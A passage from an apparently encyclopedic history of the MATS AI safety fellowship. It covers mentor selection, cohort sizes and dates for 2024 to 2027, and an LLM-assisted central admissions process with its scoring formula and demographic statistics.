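Akash, a commenter who worked in AI policy, thought most scholars could do more good outside AI companies such as DeepMind, by joining government AI safety institutes or independent evaluators such as METR, or by starting something new. Akash argued that the companies could already attract and pay talented people, while governance had far too few. Kidd replied that many scholars worked on topics where the leading teams were at those companies, and that new organizations struggled to raise money. Nanda, who acknowledged his bias as a DeepMind employee, added that the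 companies' alignment teams did good work and were good places to learn, and that inexperienced researchers who start organizations usually fail.

Akash agreed with much of this but said it did not answer the question, which was whether supplying these companies was the *best* use of the program. MATS chose the mentors and the selection process, so it could not treat its scholars' interests as outside its control. Another fellowship, ERA, was giving two thirds of its places to governance and technical governance.

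MATS's main defense was that governance mentors were hard to find. It had approached seven for the summer, but only one was interested, and it had little more success in the winter. It thought other fellowships had already recruited most of the available people, and that some were wary of its links to the Berkeley alignment community. By its own account, it turned down only about two of the people who offered to mentor in the summer, which supports the claim that mentors were scarce.

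This explains the lack of governance research better than it explains the amount of interpretability research. MATS couldn't afford to give every mentor as many scholars as they wanted, so it decided how many each could take. It gave Nanda ten, about a sixth of the cohort. MATS later agreed that interpretability had been overrepresented and planned to reduce interpretability's share of scholars' research from 44% to 35% in the next program.

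## Summer 2024 to 2026: cohort pages and admissions data

Between mid-2024 and the end of 2026, MATS added London as a second site, lengthened the extension, and went from two programs a year to three. The dates and sizes below come from its own pages, and the counts of completed applications from *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of MATS's 2026 selection analysis.

| Program | Research phase | Weeks | Scholars | Mentors | Applications |
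|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | June 17 – August 23, 2024 | 10 | about 90 | 40 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 (7.0) | January 6 – March 14, 2025 | 10 | 77 | 38 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | June 16 – August 22, 2025 | 10 | 98 | 57 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2025–26 (9.0) | January 5 – March 27, 2026 | 12 | 87 | over 50 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 (10.0) | June – August 2026 | 12 | 120 planned | 100 planned | 2,210 |
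| Autumn 2026 (11.0) | September 28 – December 4, 2026 | 10 | – | – | – |
| Winter 2027 | January 19 – April 10, 2027 | 12 | – | – | – |

The cohort sizes don't quite match MATS's totals. In spring 2024, MATS counted 213 scholars since 2021. Adding the next three cohorts gives about 478, but MATS counted 446 in its announcement of the Summer 2026 program. Perhaps some people took part twice and MATS counted them once.

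### Summer 2024 and Winter 2024–25

Summer 2024 had 40 mentors, which MATS describes as its broadest selection up to then. At least four of them were in governance. MATS's home page that spring listed 24 mentors, two of them in governance, so MATS probably recruited the others later. Applicants who passed a general first stage received problems set by the mentors they wanted, and some mentors expected these to take about ten hours. The extension ran from September 9 to December 20 in Berkeley and at LISA, according to MATS's *Program Overview*.

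The winter program kept the same format. MATS (2024) described a ten-week program, held twice a year in Berkeley, with an optional four-month extension, by default in London. Each mentor still reviewed applicants independently. The main change was how MATS chose mentors.

### How MATS chose mentors

In 2022 the organizers treated mentors' time as the scarce resource, but by Winter 2024–25 they had more of it than they could use. That winter, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 scholars in total, while MATS expected to accept 80. MATS published its process for choosing among the mentor applicants.

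MATS first listed about 100 candidate advisors, invited about 30, and recruited the 12 who were available. They came from nonprofits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Most rated only applicants in areas they knew. For each applicant, advisors gave a score from 1 to 10, the minimum and ideal number of scholars the applicant should have, and their confidence in the rating, and declared any conflict of interest. The median applicant had four reviewers, and only one applicant, who applied late, had fewer than three.

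MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7. It also accepted some with averages between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it thought its panel might be biased. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialists' ratings. It then divided the scholars using the advisors' recommendations and, for returning mentors, ratings from earlier scholars and research managers.

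MATS accepted one prominent researcher who expressed interest after it had expected to finish. Some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS had offered them, so it offered more to other mentors and turned to its waiting list, but it still ended up three scholars short of 80.

Interpretability researchers had the lowest acceptance rate.

| Field | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
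| Oversight and control (supervising AI systems and containing those that misbehave) | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations (testing for dangerous abilities or behavior) | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Agency (theory of agents and how they interact) | 15 | 6 | 10 |

Interpretability mentors supervised 23% of scholars, below the 35% MATS had planned for the previous program. Governance mentors supervised 10%, despite the earlier calls for more governance work. MATS had earlier said that governance mentors were hard to find, but this no longer seems enough to explain the low share, since MATS accepted 6 of the 15 who applied. However, the other nine may have had low ratings, and the six may have wanted few scholars.

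MATS called the system a "chain of trust" in which it chose advisors, who chose mentors, who chose scholars. One commenter objected that statistics about unnamed advisors gave outsiders almost no way to check MATS's choice of advisors. MATS replied that anonymity encouraged honest ratings, as in academic peer review. The commenter answered that anonymous peer review was a recent invention with a poor record, and suggested letting advisors choose to be named. MATS later named ten of the twelve advisors.

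Five of the ten advisors (Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez, Buck Shlegeris, Lee Sharkey and Marius Hobbhahn) had been listed as mentors for Summer 2024. MATS ignored advisors' ratings of themselves, but past mentors still had a large say in which other research got scholars, which is a weakness of the process. All ten advised again for Summer 2025, along with five new advisors. That cohort had 115 mentor applicants and 57 mentors.

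### London, twelve weeks and longer extensions

London had hosted extensions since the early cohorts, and Summer 2025 is the first program with clear evidence that scholars could also spend the research phase there. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written in 2025, told applicants to expect to work in Berkeley, but a few UK mentors could have their scholars work in the London office, which was also open to people who could not get a US visa in time.

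London soon became a main site. When MATS announced the Summer 2026 program, it said scholars would work in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on their mentor, and the autumn program's page listed both cities as its location. Most scholars still go to Berkeley, but MATS doesn't say how many work at each site. It now arranges J-1 visas for international scholars in Berkeley but offers no visa support for London.

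The research phase ran for 12 weeks for the first time in Winter 2025–26. MATS published the dates as tentative, but MATS (2026) reports that the final symposium took place on March 28, the day after the planned end. Scholars presented 54 posters there, 17 on interpretability and 8 on governance. Both fields had a larger share of the posters than they had of scholars a year earlier, though the two kinds of share are not directly comparable.

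MATS lengthened its planned extensions twice. The extension after Winter 2024–25 was to last about four months. The 2025 FAQ listed four to six months for the extension after Winter 2025–26, and by December 22, 2025, MATS (2025) was advertising six to twelve months to applicants for Summer 2026. The Winter 2025–26 scholars applied under the four-to-six-month offer but finished after MATS had announced the longer one.

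Scholars previously had to find a grant for their extension during the research phase. According to the current version of MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, MATS now arranges the stipend, housing and computing. A scholar's chance of staying on therefore depends less on whether an outside fund approves an application within a few weeks.

The exact share of scholars who stay is unclear. The December 2025 announcement put the historical figure at about 75% of scholars. The call for the autumn program gave over 80% of scholars, while the current FAQ gives about 80% of those who apply. The last two figures agree only if almost everyone applies. All three figures are well above the 57% whom MATS accepted after Winter 2023–24.

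### Central admissions in Summer 2026

MATS announced Summer 2026 as its largest program, with 120 scholars and 100 mentors, or 1.2 scholars per mentor. Summer 2024 had more than two scholars per mentor, but the change doesn't necessarily mean that scholars got more supervision. One Summer 2026 stream, the "megastream", pooled mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations. Dozens of researchers were to pitch projects in the first week, and each project would then have a primary mentor and sometimes co-mentors. If MATS counted everyone in the pool as a mentor, the 100 includes people with only a small role.

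This was also the first program with central admissions, although MATS had added a partial central review to the streams' own in Winter 2025–26. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 people, after removing seven duplicate entries, and follows them through three stages:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose broad research areas, called tracks. A large language model (LLM) screened out those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991.
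2. LLMs scored the remaining applications against written criteria, and 804 people advanced. This stage removed more applicants than either of the others.
3. Applicants chose streams, whose mentors could set tests or hold interviews. The streams ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

The empirical track, for people who would run experiments on AI systems, attracted 1,683 of the applicants. Its score was

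0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

Relevance was 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they had applied to, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it was distant. Technical execution was a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). The policy and technical governance tracks used different criteria, with analytical communication in place of technical execution.

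The final score ran from 0 to 4, so presumably each component did too. Take an invented applicant with 3 for research skills, 2 for machine learning engineering, 4 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 2 for soft skills. Technical execution comes to 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 3.0. The total then depends on relevance:

- **Direct (1.0):** 0.50 × 3 × 1.0 + 0.35 × 3.0 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.50 + 1.05 + 0.30 = 2.85
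- **Distant (0.60):** 0.50 × 3 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 3.0 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.90 + 1.05 + 0.30 = 2.25

MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives an average score of 2.46 for empirical applicants who reached the third stage and 1.78 for most of those rejected at the second. The invented applicant would score above 2.46 with direct experience and below it with distant experience. With distant experience, full marks for everything except research skills would raise the total only to 2.90. The formula therefore makes it hard for even strong researchers to move in from a distant field.

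MATS planned to advance about 600 people to the third stage by score, but some applicants got there in other ways. 133 empirical applicants advanced because an LLM recommended them for particular streams, and 14 advanced because of top results on a coding test. Nanda also ran his own selection process. Fourteen of his trainees had failed the second stage, and streams ranked 8 of them.

### How well the score worked

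MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* tested the score on empirical applicants who had reached the third stage. A randomly chosen applicant ranked by a stream had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant ranked by none about 68% of the time (95% interval 63–72%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. The score was therefore informative, but it left much to the mentors' judgment.

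MATS first set the weights by judgment, then fitted them to mentors' rankings in *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* The fitting raised the weight for mathematics and cut the weight for machine learning engineering to zero. The success rate rose only from 67% to 71%, with overlapping intervals, so the exact weights matter little.

These tests show whether the score agreed with mentors' choices, which may not be the same as predicting good research. For example, MATS found that in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, the CodeSignal programming test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. That is weaker evidence against the test than it looks, because mentors rated only admitted scholars, and admissions had probably already screened out many weak programmers.

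Some of the analysis's recommendations do not follow from its numbers. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* suggests rejecting the bottom 30–40% of empirical applicants at the third stage, on the grounds that none had a real chance. But its table shows that streams ranked about 32 people from the bottom 30%, a quarter of everyone they ranked in that sample. Some of these people probably came in by the other routes, but a strict cutoff would have excluded them too unless MATS made exceptions.

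MATS's method notes in the unsigned analysis mention "project memory" and a file called CLAUDE.md, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's AI coding tool, so an AI system probably did at least part of the work. Because the analysis is dated May 10, 2026, before the summer program began, it can give the number of offers but not the number of people who attended.

### Applicants by gender

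Central review, which was partly blinded, could have changed who got in. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares the share of each gender that passed by receiving an offer or a place on the waiting list. Brackets give 95% intervals, and the last two columns are calculated from C6's counts.

| Cohort | Men who passed | Women who passed | Non-binary people who passed | Women among applicants | Non-binary people among applicants |
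|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 8.2% (5.9–11.4) | 11.1% (6.7–17.8) | 14.3% (4.0–39.9) | 24.4% | 2.7% |
| 8.0 | 7.0% (5.2–9.4) | 5.3% (3.0–9.0) | 10.0% (2.8–30.1) | 27.0% | 2.4% |
| 9.0 | 9.3% (7.0–12.2) | 10.2% (6.8–15.2) | 18.2% (5.1–47.7) | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| 10.0 | 8.3% (6.7–10.2) | 7.0% (4.9–9.8) | 4.0% (0.7–19.5) | 31.3% | 1.8% |

Women passed more often than men in 7.0 and 9.0 and less often in 8.0 and 10.0, but the intervals overlap in every cohort. Between 9.0 and 10.0, women's pass rate fell by about two percentage points relative to men's, which could easily be chance. MATS's finding of no dramatic change is fair, but a single centrally reviewed cohort isn't enough to rule out a modest effect. The non-binary figures are too small to interpret, with one person out of 25 passing in 10.0.

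Women's share of applicants rose in every cohort, but the non-binary share fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. MATS writes that the share of "Women and Non-binary applicants" grew from cohort to cohort, which is true of the two groups combined, whose share rose from 27% to 33%.

Missing data is a bigger problem, because the table covers only 54–62% of each cohort's completed applications. In 10.0, 7.8% of applicants in the table passed, compared with about 10% of the rest, so the table is unrepresentative in at least this respect. The results for 7.0 and 8.0 also use a proxy for passing instead of offer records, which makes comparisons with the later cohorts less reliable. The data on race have the same weaknesses, as well as smaller groups and many missing answers in 9.0.

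In MATS's table, the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree falls from 44% in 6.0 to 35% in 10.0, although MATS says this share is growing and describes a slow trend toward applicants with fewer formal qualifications. The share with doctorates rises to 28% by 9.0 and then drops to 8% in 10.0. The 10.0 categories add up to only 75%, so this drop may come from a change in how MATS recorded the answers.

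### Autumn 2026 and the plans for 2027

MATS called Autumn 2026 its first autumn cohort and part of a shift to three programs a year. With the winter and summer programs, it brought the 2026 total to three. MATS has so far set dates for two programs in 2027, one in winter and one in summer (planned for June 1 to August 20). The Autumn 2026 program went back to ten weeks, perhaps to fit between the summer program and the end-of-year holidays, but both 2027 programs are planned to last twelve.

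In Summer 2026, MATS changed its tracks from research topics such as interpretability to broader kinds of work such as "empirical" and "theory", so track figures no longer show how much of the program goes to interpretability. According to MATS, the autumn program introduced tracks in biosecurity and in founding organizations or building the field.

The stipend is rising again after the cut of 2023–24. It was $14,400 for the twelve weeks of Winter 2025–26, still $30 an hour, and $15,000 for Summer 2026. For Winter 2027 it is $19,200, or $40 an hour, which was the rate before the cut.

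Admissions for Winter 2027 remain centralized but rely more on tests. All applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those on the empirical track who pass the first stage then take one or two standard assessments of research judgment and technical skill, and choose streams only if they do well enough. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. The selection analysis had advised giving CodeSignal less weight or dropping it, but MATS still uses a coding test, though not necessarily CodeSignal. Applicants may not use LLMs to write their answers unless a test allows it. Mentors and applicants then rank each other, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to match them, making each successful applicant a single offer.
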